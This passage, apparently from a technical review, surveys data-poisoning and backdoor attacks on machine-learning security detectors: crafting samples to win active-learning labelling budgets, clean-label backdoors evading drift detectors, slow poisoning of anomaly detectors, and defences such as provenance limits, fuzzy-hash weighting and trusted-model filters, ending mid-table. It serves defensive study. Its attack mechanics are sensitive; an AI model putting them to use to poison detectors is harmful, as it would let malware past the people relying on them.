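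Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tested the labelling step on SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform, using their own model as the victim. By default, SageMaker sent an image to paid workers if the gap between the top two probabilities was below 0.5. Every crafted image qualified, and the workers gave 98.1% of them the label the attacker wanted. They labelled 99.1% of clean images correctly. This is good evidence that crafted samples can pass a real selection rule and real annotators. However, the rule had no fixed budget, so the crafted images did not have to compete with others to be labelled.

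They did have to compete in the experiments by Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. The classifier chose 1% of a pool of images in each of ten rounds. The attacker poisoned 0.5% or 1% of the pool with a faint wave pattern, starting from images the classifier already found uncertain. A search program then altered each image repeatedly, keeping the version with the highest entropy. With 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 pool poisoned, the results after ten rounds were:

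| Selection rule | Crafted images selected, without the search | Crafted images selected, with the search | Attack success rate, with the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Almost all of the selected poison images were chosen in the first round. The entropy rule selected 89.4% of the poison in that round, which made up about 45% of the round's labels, close to the made-up example in which crafted files fill half the budget. By the tenth round, the attacker's share of all new labels had fallen to about 4.5%, but random selection would have made it only about 0.4%.

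Even if the crafted samples are selected, the attack works only if the classifier learns the trigger. When Zhi and colleagues forced every crafted image into the first round, the wave pattern succeeded only 46% of the time at this poisoning rate. The best result in any of their settings was 94%. In one comparison, a different trigger's success rate stayed at around 10% even with every crafted image selected.

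The attacker in these tests had full access to the classifier. When Zhi and colleagues crafted the images on one model and submitted them to another, selection and attack success both fell to about the level of random sampling, even when the models differed only in their random starting values. Images that one model classified with low confidence were often easy for another. This seriously limits the attack, because an outsider needs either the model itself or, as in Double-Cross, a great many queries to it.

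An attacker who could poison samples after selection would not need to get the model to select them. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, found that this consistently worked better on images than poisoning beforehand, but noted that attackers usually can't control which samples the model selects. An outsider would therefore probably succeed less often than in experiments that skip the selection step.

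### How much carries over from images to malware

Both complete attacks used only images, but the budget arithmetic also applies to malware because it depends only on scores and the number of files. Selection could concentrate the attacker's samples even more with malware. Zhi and colleagues' classifier could label 10% of its pool, so selection could raise the attacker's share of the labeled samples at most tenfold. A team that labels 200 files out of 100,000 labels only 0.2%, so the limit is 500-fold.

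Margin sampling was the hardest of the three uncertainty rules to attack in the image tests, because the attacker had optimised for entropy, and with ten classes high entropy doesn't guarantee a small margin. It does with two classes, so margin sampling should not have the same advantage in a malware detector that only separates malicious from benign.

Crafting the samples is harder with programs than with images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Still, Xin and colleagues' search greatly changed the scores of harmless Windows files, and moving a score to the middle of the range should be no harder than moving it to the top. But the attacker has to place the score precisely. If just 1% of a pool of 100,000 files are borderline, a crafted file must score closer to the middle than most of those 1,000 to get one of the 200 places. The model may also change between the day the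 attacker crafts the file and the day the operator ranks it.

Analysts also examine files much more closely than paid image labelers examine pictures, but this helps less than it seems to because the attacker wants the files labeled correctly. To stop the attack, an analyst would have to notice that a harmless file had unusual features, or that dozens of files in the queue shared them, and have some way to act on it besides choosing between two labels.

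The current model scores harmless files near its decision boundary as at least partly malicious, and such files made the most effective clean-label poison. A rule that favours files near the boundary when choosing what the analyst labels therefore favours the attacker's more effective poison.

### Drift detectors as the gatekeeper

Many malware pipelines choose files for review by how unfamiliar they look rather than how uncertain the model is. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks on two drift detectors built for malware, CADE and Transcendent. To get malware through, an attacker needs the classifier to classify the file as benign and the drift detector to leave it out of the 500 files that the analyst reviews.

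CADE trains a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers, which place the file at a point in a small space. Training pulls files of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. It also requires that the network can rebuild the original features from the compressed numbers, so that the space keeps details about individual files. For each class $i$, CADE finds the centre of the training files and compares a new file's distance from it, $d_i(x)$, with the median distance $\tilde{d}_i$ for that class:

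$$A_i(x) = \frac{|d_i(x) - \tilde{d}_i|}{b\,\tilde{d}_i}$$

Here $b$ is a constant. The drift score is the smaller of the values for the benign and malicious classes, so a file ranks high only if it fits neither.

Transcendent measures how well a file fits a class by which side of a dividing line it falls on and how far from the line it is. For each class, it calculates the share of that class's training files that fit no better than the new file. The share for the predicted class is the file's credibility, and 1 minus the highest share for any other class is its confidence. Transcendent multiplies the two and sends the files with the lowest products to the analyst. A file with shares of 0.6 for benign and 0.1 for malicious gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and probably stays out of the queue, while one with 0.05 and 0.02 gets 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 and ranks near the top.

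CADE and Transcendent can disagree about the same file. A file with extreme feature values may lie far beyond the ordinary benign files, on the side away from malware. CADE treats it as drifted because it is far from the centres of both classes, but Transcendent may treat it as safely benign because it is far from the line dividing them.

Yang, Lie and Papernot used Windows files from the Bodmas data set and Android apps from Androzoo. The defender trained a small neural network as the classifier, along with one of the drift detectors, and then received new files from two months later. The attacker trained stand-in models on the 10% of the training files it knew. It used a stand-in for either the classifier or CADE's network to search for one fixed change that would make any malware look benign. The attacker used that change both to evade the defender's unmodified models and as the trigger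 for a clean-label backdoor.

The trigger was already very effective without any poisoning. These are the average success rates against the classifier alone, for triggers designed on the stand-in classifier:

| Data and trigger size | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, a quarter of the maximum change | 77.7% | 85.5% | 1,000 |
| Windows, maximum change | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
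| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% | 4,000 |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% | 4,000 |

With large triggers, poisoning added almost nothing, because the modified malware already evaded the clean classifier. The small triggers give a better idea of the poison's effect, which was about 8 percentage points on Windows and 16 on Android. Yang, Lie and Papernot used the large triggers in their main poisoning tests against the drift detectors.

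Drift detection made large changes riskier for the attacker. Against CADE with no poisoning, the attacker's overall success could fall as changes grew, because extreme feature values moved the malware away from the centre of the benign class and into the review queue. Against Transcendent, large changes designed on the stand-in classifier worked better because they moved the malware further from the dividing line. Transcendent was easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal representation of files than when it used CADE's, probably because ordinary classifier training does not push the two classes as far apart.

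An operator could split the review budget between the two scores, so that malware would have to look familiar by both measures to avoid review. Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test that combination.

### Why more poison sometimes lowered success

The attacker's overall success sometimes fell as the number of poisoned samples rose, both against CADE and against Transcendent when it used CADE's compressed space. The classifier did not cause the drop, since its error rate on triggered malware stayed level or increased.

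Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute the fall to the requirement that CADE's network can reconstruct each file's features, which forces it to give different poisoned files different positions. Because these files all carry the benign label, training also pulls them towards the benign centre, where room is limited. As more poisoned files arrive, the network places files with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger moves outwards too, so it looks less like an ordinary benign file and is more likely to reach the analyst.

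Their measurements partly support this. In a Windows test with a network that compresses each file to eight numbers, the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned samples to 2.33 with 1,000. With a network that keeps 128 numbers, the distance did not increase over the same range, as expected if the smaller space had been too crowded. But on Android, the distance also grew in the larger network for triggers designed on a stand-in for CADE. Android files have about seven times as many features, so even 128 numbers may be too few. Retraining without the rebuilding requirement would test the explanation directly, but the paper does not report such a test.

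The result is an exception, since a stronger attack is usually expected to succeed more often. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) makes the related point that a stronger attack may also be easier to detect. An operator shouldn't rely on this effect for protection, because an attacker who knows about it can send fewer files.

The experiment also favors the attacker, because Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that every sample the defender added before retraining came from the attacker. They did this to isolate the effect of the poison, but it is the extreme case in which crafted files fill the entire budget. In the largest Android test, the defender added 4,000 poisoned apps, almost as many as the 4,103 apps in the whole month's intake. Real updates would also include files the attacker did not craft, some of them new malware, and these would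 change both the classifier and the layout of CADE's space.

The attack also requires the poisoned harmless files to look unfamiliar enough for the defender to add them, and the malware that later carries the same trigger to look familiar enough to stay out of the queue. This is possible in principle, because retraining on the poisoned files should make the trigger more familiar. But the experiment started after the poisoned files had been added, so it tested only the second requirement.

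### Crowding the queue and staying out of it

An attacker needs much less skill to waste an analyst's time against a drift detector than against uncertainty sampling. Exploiting uncertainty sampling requires knowing enough about the model to craft files that fall on its decision boundary, while a drift detector flags almost any sufficiently strange file. The attacker can then use such files as decoys to push a real attack down the analyst's list.

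*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) considers this kind of manipulation for a system that reads commands from machines running Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. The system looks for intruders who misuse tools that come with Windows, and sends analysts both unusual commands and commands whose classification is uncertain. An intruder could first run a series of odd but harmless commands, which would lower the chance that an analyst picks the malicious one. The paper argues that these decoys would probably backfire, because analysts would investigate the machine that produced them and find the real attack.

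That argument is reasonable for commands, because each one comes from a known machine. It is much weaker for files on a public scanning service, where the decoys need not have any connection to the malware they protect. The paper also considers poisoning infeasible, on the grounds that backdoors typically need about 1% of the training data and an intruder could not control enough machines to supply it. But its classifier learns from the commands that analysts label, and an attacker's share of those can be far higher than their share of all the commands collected.

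Decoys can also mislead a drift detector that monitors whole batches of data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how injecting unusual data during a stable period raises a false alarm, and how injecting it during real drift can misdirect the model's adaptation or cancel it out. If the alarm automatically starts retraining, the attacker could choose when retraining happens, for instance when poisoned files are already in the pool.

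The effect of malware that stays out of the review queue depends on how the pipeline treats unreviewed files. In the system by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, reviewers considered only files that VirusTotal's scanners had not flagged. The system labelled these files malicious if the current model confidently detected them, sent as many of the rest to reviewers as the budget allowed, and added the remainder to the training data as benign. Malware that evaded the scanners, the model and the reviewers therefore trained the next model to treat similar files as benign. Saul and colleagues cite evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them, so many developers already work to evade the scanners.

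When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested SageMaker, it similarly bypassed human workers for images that the current model classified by a wide margin. It gave these images the model's label and used them in the next round of training. An attacker could therefore aim for a confident wrong verdict instead of an uncertain one. Leaving unreviewed files out of training prevents this attack but discards most of the data.

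Random reviews can show whether malware is getting into the unreviewed files, but only if there is a lot of it. If 1% of the files that the model confidently passes are malware, 100 random reviews have a 63% chance of finding at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is under 10%. These 100 reviews keep an attacker from taking over the labeling budget, but they will usually miss a small, well-hidden campaign. Analysts' labels can help a poisoned model recover, but they have to reach the right files first.

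## What repeated retraining does to an attack

Almost all the experiments described so far trained or retrained a detector only once on poisoned data. A detector in service is retrained every week or month. This could help the defender, because new clean samples may outweigh the poison, or the attacker, because each poisoned model may let in more poison than the one before. The mathematics is clearest for detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything too far from it.

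### How far an attacker can drag an average

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that turns each web request into a point and averages $n$ such points to get a centre. The detector accepts any new request within a distance $r$ of the centre, then updates the centre because normal traffic changes. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious request that lies farther than $r$ from the centre. They can't alter the stored points but can send new ones. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows where the centre is, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate it.

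The best point to send lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector would reject a point further out, and a point closer in would move the centre less. If the detector keeps all its old points, the $k$-th attack point is one of $n+k$ and moves the centre by $r/(n+k)$. Measured in radii, $i$ attack points therefore shift the centre by

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

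Each attack point has less effect than the last because the average includes more points. If the detector instead stores only $n$ points and drops an old one for every new one, each attack point moves the centre by $r/n$, and the shift is simply $i/n$. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the attacker needs about this many:

| Shift needed, in radii | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
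|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A detector must forget old data to keep up with concept drift, and this forgetting makes a distant target much easier for an attacker to reach but makes little difference for a near one. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 real exploits against recorded web traffic and found that the furthest lay only 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. When the detector remembered 250 points, an attacker who sent all the new traffic had to overwrite at most 35% of them.

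The $i/n$ result holds on average when the detector drops a random old point. A sliding window, which drops the oldest point, is no safer, because it first removes the legitimate points that were holding the centre in place. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point most similar to the new one, but the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points.

### Honest traffic sets a ceiling

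In these calculations, the attacker sends every new point. Suppose they send only a share $\nu$ and the rest is honest traffic whose average stays where it was. For a detector with a fixed memory, the expected shift then changes with each new point as follows:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i + \frac{1}{n}\bigl[\nu - (1-\nu)D_i\bigr]$$

The attacker's push is constant, but the honest points pull the centre back harder the further it has moved. The two balance at a displacement of $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, where $\nu$ is the attacker's share of the traffic, and on average the centre moves no further however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by 0.053 radii, and a shift of three radii would require 75%.

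Keeping all the old points slows the attacker down but doesn't lower this ceiling. With 1,000 initial points and a 5% share, the centre moves 90% of the way to the ceiling after about 2,400 new points if the detector's memory has a fixed size, and after about 10,300 if it keeps everything.

By the formula, an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 exploits they used. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for an exploit at the top of that range. It failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the formula is quite accurate for this detector. Generating 15% of the requests to a busy public site would be difficult and easy to notice, but one machine might be enough on a quiet internal server.

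The ceiling also depends on the detector continuing to learn from honest traffic. Once the centre has moved, some honest requests fall outside the accepted region. A detector that trains only on what it accepts will drop them, which weakens honest traffic's pull on the centre. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate and stopping updates if it passes a limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the ceiling for an attacker who sends 15% of the traffic rises only from 0.176 to 0.182 radii.

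The model leaves out drift in normal traffic, which was the reason for retraining. If normal requests drifted towards the exploit on their own, the attacker would need less poisoning than the formula predicts.

### Poison that grows week by week

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested slow poisoning on a more complicated detector. It watches all the links of a backbone network at once and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic. It raises an alarm if too much of the traffic in a five-minute slot doesn't fit those patterns. The attacker controls one node and plans to flood a particular route. They first send extra traffic of varying volume along that route, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

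*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a defence, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives detailed results for the attack and the defence. On recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods before poisoning. It missed 28% after the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% for one week. To raise the miss rate to 50% in one week, the attacker had to increase average traffic by about 18%.

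Nelson then retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding any time slots it had flagged. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks. With increases of 15% a week, it missed more than 70% after three weeks, and with increases of 2%, it missed more than half by the tenth week.

The weekly filter did little to stop this. Under the slower schedules, the detector discarded only about 5% of the attacker's traffic. Under the 15% schedule it discarded more at first, but the rate fell to the same level within about a month, because by then the model had been trained on so much poison that it classified new poison as normal.

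Slow poisoning was less conspicuous than a one-week attack, but it ended up needing almost as much added traffic. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, close to the 18% that achieved the same result in one week. The comparison is rough, because Nelson used simulated traffic for the longer attacks. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. Nelson argues that a detector that fails on steady simulated traffic would also fail on real traffic. That is plausible, although changes in real traffic could also disrupt the attacker's schedule.

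The defence, called ANTIDOTE, retrains on the same weekly schedule but measures variation using medians, so a minority of extreme time slots has little influence on what it learns. It also sets an alarm threshold that fits the data better. After ten weeks of 1% or 2% growth, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods. Under the 5% and 15% schedules, its misses peaked within a few weeks and then fell, because the growing poison had not shifted the model enough for the poison to look normal and the detector rejected more of it each week.

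Retraining therefore strengthened the attack on the PCA detector and weakened it on ANTIDOTE, even though the traffic and schedules were the same. ANTIDOTE was also almost as accurate as the PCA detector on clean data. But the attacker had designed the extra traffic to fool PCA, and Nelson leaves open how well an attack designed for ANTIDOTE would work.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) point out that retraining also exposes detectors in industrial plants to poisoning. One type of detector, the autoencoder, is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces a reading badly. *Can't Boil This Frog*, however, found that autoencoders retrained on live plant data were fairly robust to poisoning.

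### How long poison stays in the training set

A malware classifier learns from labelled files instead of an average, but its operator also has to decide how much old data to keep. Suppose the operator starts with 120,000 clean files and adds 10,000 a month. An attacker gets 100 poisoned files into the first month's batch, or into every month's. These are the resulting poisoning rates:

| Month | Keep everything, one poisoned batch | Keep everything, poison every month | Keep 12 months, one poisoned batch | Keep 12 months, poison every month |
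|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 12 | 0.04% | 0.50% | 0.08% | 1.00% |
| 24 | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 60 | 0.01% | 0.83% | 0% | 1.00% |

Retraining on only the last 12 months of data removes a single poisoned batch completely after a year, while retraining on the full archive only dilutes it. If the attacker keeps going, the poisoned share of the training data ends up near 1% either way, which is the attacker's share of the monthly intake. It gets there much sooner with the 12-month window, so discarding old data helps a persistent attacker.

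The safer choice again depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of files. After five years of monthly poisoning, the archive has a lower poisoning rate than the window, but it holds 6,000 poisoned files and the window only 1,200. The archive is therefore more dangerous if the attack needs a fixed number of files.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) similarly distinguishes attackers who poison a limited number of training rounds from those who poison a constant proportion of them. It proves that a model defended by verifying one round against another still converges if the number of poisoned rounds grows more slowly than the total, for example from 10 in the first 100 rounds to 100 in the first 10,000. The proof does not cover an attacker who poisons one month in every twelve indefinitely.

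### When the model itself remembers

Deleting the poisoned files removes their influence only if the operator then trains a new model from scratch. Continuing to train the current neural network on new data is quicker, but the network can retain what it learned from the poisoned files after they are deleted.

Networks that are retrained repeatedly tend to forget what they learned earlier, including ordinary backdoors. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, cite newer attacks designed to last, including one that places the backdoor in neurons that later training hardly changes. They also explain how the usual remedies for forgetting can preserve a backdoor. Some methods limit changes to the weights that mattered for earlier data, which may include the weights that hold the backdoor. Others freeze part of the network after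 each round, or store some old examples and mix them into later training.

Stored examples are a particular risk for intrusion detectors. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that if an attacker flips the label of a stored example, the detector trains on it again at every later update, so the damage compounds. How fast it compounds would depend on how often the operator replaces the stored examples. Operators should inspect the store more carefully than new training data, since it is small enough to check and the detector trains on each error in it many times.

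Methods that store no old examples avoid this problem but are not safe either. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes an attack that needs to poison only one round of training, whereas most of the earlier attacks it compares poisoned several. The attacker sees the training stream only once and has no access to the trained model. The paper adds that most standard defences don't suit this kind of training. An operator who has discarded the old data also can't go back and search it for poison.

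### Labels that the model assigns itself

Some pipelines let the current model label part of its own training data, as in the VirusTotal experiment by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues. This technique is called pseudo-labelling, and *ADAPT* (2025) proposes it as a way for malware detectors to keep up with concept drift. It saves analysts' time, but the next model trains on any labels the current one gets wrong.

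*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes an attack on image classifiers that train on both labeled and unlabeled pictures. The attacker wanted the model to misclassify one particular picture and could add only unlabeled pictures. They chose a picture that already had the label they wanted and added a series of blends between it and the target. During training, the model gave that label to the blends most like the labeled picture, then extended it to the next ones until it reached the target. Blends equal to 0.1% of the data were enough, or 50 pictures in a set of 50,000. The more accurate training methods were also more vulnerable.

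The blends work like the points on the edge of the centroid detector's accepted region, since each one is similar enough to accepted data to get the label that the next one depends on. Building such a series from programs would be harder, because the feature values halfway between two programs may not correspond to any possible file. The 0.1% figure shows that self-labelling can be fragile, but it is weak evidence of how many files an attack on a malware detector would take.

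Retraining could also reinforce a backdoor in a malware detector. Once the backdoor works, malware with the trigger gets a confident benign verdict. If the pipeline accepts that verdict as a label, every new piece of this malware it collects becomes another training example with the trigger and a benign label. The original poison would leave a 12-month training window after a year, but these new examples would by then have replaced it, with no extra work by the attacker. To break the cycle, the operator needs a label from another source, such as a later antivirus scan or an analyst, and has to let it overrule the model's.

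### How quickly a detector recovers on its own

Correct new labels can also repair a poisoned detector even if nobody has noticed the attack. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) measured this on Android apps in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*. They flipped some of the labels in a training set from 2014, then updated the detector over the following four years with correctly labelled new apps chosen by uncertainty sampling. They compared its F1 score each month with that of a detector that had started with clean labels and gone through the same updates.

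On average, the poisoned detector took nine months to come within 0.05 of the clean one, and it stayed that close in 70% of later months. Under stricter definitions of recovery, it stayed within 0.01 in 53% of later months and fully matched the clean one in only 42%. These averages cover three types of model and flipped-label rates from low to high, so they are a poor guide to any single case.

An earlier test shows how much depends on the amount of poison. For *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) followed two detectors for 24 months and counted the months until each came within 0.02 of its clean version. These are the results for Drebin, a well-known Android detector:

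| Share of new apps labelled | 2% of labels flipped | 4% flipped | 8% flipped | 16% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 16 | 21 | More than 24 |
| 4% | 8 | 12 | 19 | More than 24 |
| 8% | 7 | 8 | 14 | More than 24 |
| 16% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 19 |

Labelling more apps speeds up recovery, but not enough to offset a proportional increase in poisoning. Each time the labelling and poisoning rates both double, recovery takes longer, rising from 9 months to 12, 14 and 19. The second detector, MaMaDroid, was less accurate than Drebin in nearly every comparison, but at the highest poisoning rate it recovered within 24 months under all four labelling rates. An operator therefore can't use a detector's normal performance to predict how well it will recover.

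A poisoned detector can work poorly even when the gap between it and the clean one is small. Drift lowers the clean detector's score too, and the gap can close partly because both miss the same new malware. Comparing them is still the right way to isolate the effect of the poison, but an operator would also want to know the poisoned detector's actual score.

These results provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps injecting poison. McFadden and colleagues flipped labels only in the first training set, so all later labels were correct. This is the favourable case in the table of poisoning rates, where a single batch becomes a smaller share of the archive or drops out of the window. With fresh poison every month, the rate would not fall, and the detector might never perform nearly as well as the clean one. The attacker also did not interfere with the selection rule. McFadden and colleagues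 list poisoning that takes time into account as a question for future research.

Their results don't apply to backdoors either. New apps contradict a flipped label because many of them resemble the mislabelled app and carry the right label. Hardly any ordinary file contains a backdoor's trigger, so years of clean data can fail to contradict the backdoor. Correctly labelled malware with the trigger would contradict it, but uncertainty sampling rarely sends such malware to an analyst. Operators should therefore repair a backdoored model deliberately rather than wait for retraining to remove the backdoor.

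Clean-label backdoors in malware detectors have been tested even less over repeated retraining. Yang, Lie and Papernot retrained their classifier and drift detector only once after adding the poison. They found that more poison sometimes lowered the attacker's success, but they did not test whether this holds over several rounds, when the poisoned drift detector would choose the next samples.

### Telling hostile drift from real drift

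An operator could limit the build-up by keeping the model from adapting to changes that an attacker has caused. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk argue that ordinary drift detectors can't identify such changes, because they measure only how much the data have changed. A detector that rejected everything unfamiliar would block the poison, but it would also stop the model from learning about new malware.

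Hostile drift can take two forms. In the first, an attacker scatters individual poisoned samples through the stream. This won't set off a false drift alarm by itself, but it can slow or distort the model's response to real drift. An outlier filter may catch some of these samples if the poisoning rate is low. In the second, the attacker builds a coherent group of samples that looks like a new kind of data. This takes more knowledge of the real data, but it can set off a false alarm, and outlier filters miss it because the samples resemble one another.

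Korycki and Krawczyk's own drift detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce the features and labels of recent samples. It processes the stream in batches and looks for a trend in its reproduction error. A modified training step reduces the influence of corrupted samples, so a few of them should not set off an alarm or change the network's baseline for normal data. Korycki and Krawczyk report that the detector was highly robust on both fully labelled and sparsely labelled test streams.

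The method assumes that attacks come in bursts and make up a small part of the incoming data. The poisoning of the backbone network violated the first assumption, since it grew by a few per cent every week. The second assumption is reasonable for a large public feed, but active learning can break it by multiplying the attacker's share. An operator using such a detector would do better to run it on all the incoming data, before active learning selects from it.

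Malware poses a further difficulty because attackers already cause much of the real drift in malicious files by rewriting their programs to avoid detection, and a good detector has to follow those changes. A new cluster of malicious files could be a family in use against victims or a batch made only to influence training, and the feature values may be the same in both cases. Reports of the files on unrelated customers' machines would help distinguish the two, because poison doesn't have to reach any victims, only the training set.

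## Vetting samples before they enter training

Poisoning can compound once a poisoned model helps choose or label the next training set, so the best time to stop it is before the first training run. A pipeline can check where a file came from, which other files it resembles, whether its label is plausible, whether its features are unusual and how it affects a model. Each check relies on an assumption about poisoned samples, and an attacker who knows that assumption can often evade the check.

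### Where the files come from

Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend recording each file's source and separating public submissions from internal collections and curated feeds, though they did not test this. An operator with such records can limit how much of the training set any one source supplies. Such a limit works only if an attacker can't easily pose as many sources or get files into a trusted one.

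Limiting how much of the training data can come from one channel reduces the attacker's share but may still admit enough files for a targeted attack. For example, if public uploads make up 10% of a training set of 100,000 files and an attacker supplies 2% of those uploads, the set contains 200 of the attacker's files. In the AndroVenom experiment, five doctored copies were enough to make most of the detectors flag TikTok as malicious. A limit per account or per software publisher is tighter, but attackers can get around an account limit by buying more accounts.

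Operators can be even stricter about benign files and take them only from moderated stores, as many researchers do. But these stores carry little in-house business software, so the detector may raise more false alarms on it. An attacker can also publish a harmless program in the store, or get a trigger into a shared code library, as Shapira and colleagues suggested.

### Grouping near-duplicates

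A fuzzy hash, unlike an ordinary one, changes only slightly when a file changes slightly, so the distance between two fuzzy hashes shows how similar the files are. Dolejš and colleagues used the fuzzy hash TLSH to remove near-duplicates when they built their data set. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest also comparing files by structure or learned features, and limiting how many similar files enter training or how much weight they get.

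To limit a group of $g$ similar files to the influence of $c$ files, the operator can give each file the weight

$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{g}\right)$$

With $c = 5$, each of 100 doctored copies gets a weight of 0.05, and together they count as five files. Even that may be too many, since Yang, Wang and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 56% with five copies of each target, the fewest they tested. A limit of one is safer and changes little in pipelines that already discard near-duplicates, as EMBER2024's does.

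The fuzzy-hash check relies on poisoned files resembling one another as a whole. Copies of one target usually do, but an attacker planting a backdoor can put the same trigger into a thousand unrelated programs, whose fuzzy hashes will not match.

### Second opinions from models trained on trusted data

A model trained only on trusted data can sometimes expose clean-label poison, which a sandbox run can't. The most effective poison of this kind looks malicious, so the model would probably flag it despite its benign label. The model would also flag legitimate programs that detectors mistake for malicious ones, so a mismatch between its prediction and the label doesn't by itself prove an attack.

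Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter made of three LightGBM models, trained on data kept apart from both the detector's training set and the incoming feed. Each model saw a different group of features, and a file entered training only if all three agreed. These are the results for malware with the heaviest disguise and a false benign label:

| What the model examines | Poisoned samples stopped | False positive rate on held-back files |
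|---|---|---|
| File structure | 94.2% | 4.8% |
| Byte distribution | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Strings and libraries | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| All three combined | 95.6% | Not reported |

The combined filter kept 84.5% of clean files. Adding the other two models to the structural model stopped only 1.4% more of the poison and probably caused much of the loss of clean files, since both raise more false alarms than the structural model does. They might still be useful against a disguise that doesn't change the file's structure.

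A 95.6% success rate sounds better than it looks in a real feed, because poison is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 incoming files are poisoned:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Rejected | 956 | 15,345 | 5.9% |
| Accepted | 44 | 83,655 | 0.05% |

The filter cuts the poisoning rate to about a nineteenth of what it was, but about 94% of the files it rejects are clean. An analyst team that can label 200 files a month would need nearly seven years to check this one batch of rejects. If only 0.1% of the incoming files were poisoned, fewer than one in 100 rejects would be poisoned.

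The filter also raises the attacker's costs. If only 4.4% of poisoned files get through, getting 100 into training takes roughly 2,300 submissions.

These numbers apply only to the most heavily disguised samples, but the most lightly disguised ones did the most damage. Dolejš and colleagues describe lightly disguised samples as highly detectable too, but report no filtering rate for them, so an operator can't assume that the filter stops 95.6% of the most damaging samples. When the disguised malware was correctly labeled, the detector's performance stayed stable, so correcting a label can be as safe as rejecting the file.

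*Automated poisoning attacks and defenses in malware detection systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes KuafuDet, an Android malware detector with a filter that corrects training labels. The researchers hand-picked reference apps from those the classifier rated most clearly benign or malicious. Starting from these apps, the filter uses three similarity measures to find disguised malware in the training set and relabels it as malicious.

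The strongest attack lowered the accuracy of one KuafuDet classifier from 95.0% to 64.3%, and the filter raised it back to 89.3%. The share of malware it missed rose to 62.6% under attack and fell to 12.6% with the filter. If half of the test apps were malicious, the false positive rate was about 8.8% both with and without the filter, which is far too high for a commercial product.

Chen, Xue and colleagues assume that nobody has poisoned the reference apps. This assumption is risky if the classifier already contains a backdoor, because malware with the trigger could be among the apps it classifies as most clearly benign. They also acknowledge that relabelling causes false alarms, for instance on harmless messaging apps that use the same functions as malware.

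Any filter that relies on trusted data also goes out of date. A filter trained on last year's files will misclassify some new ones, and updating it requires new data that outsiders have not influenced.

### Outlier filters

Outlier filters need no trusted data, but they rely on poisoned files having unusual features, which is true of some backdoors and not others. An isolation forest, which Utomo and colleagues also used, splits the training files at random feature values and flags a file as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

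The team that built the explanation-guided backdoors against EMBER tested an isolation forest and two other filters. They poisoned 1% of the training set, 6,000 files, using only features that an attacker could change in a real program. They tried both the independent trigger, whose values are rare in combination, and the less conspicuous combined one. The filters examined only the 32 most important features. Against LightGBM they achieved the following:

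| Trigger | Filter | Poison removed | Clean benign files removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Isolation forest | 100% | 4% | 44% | 1% |
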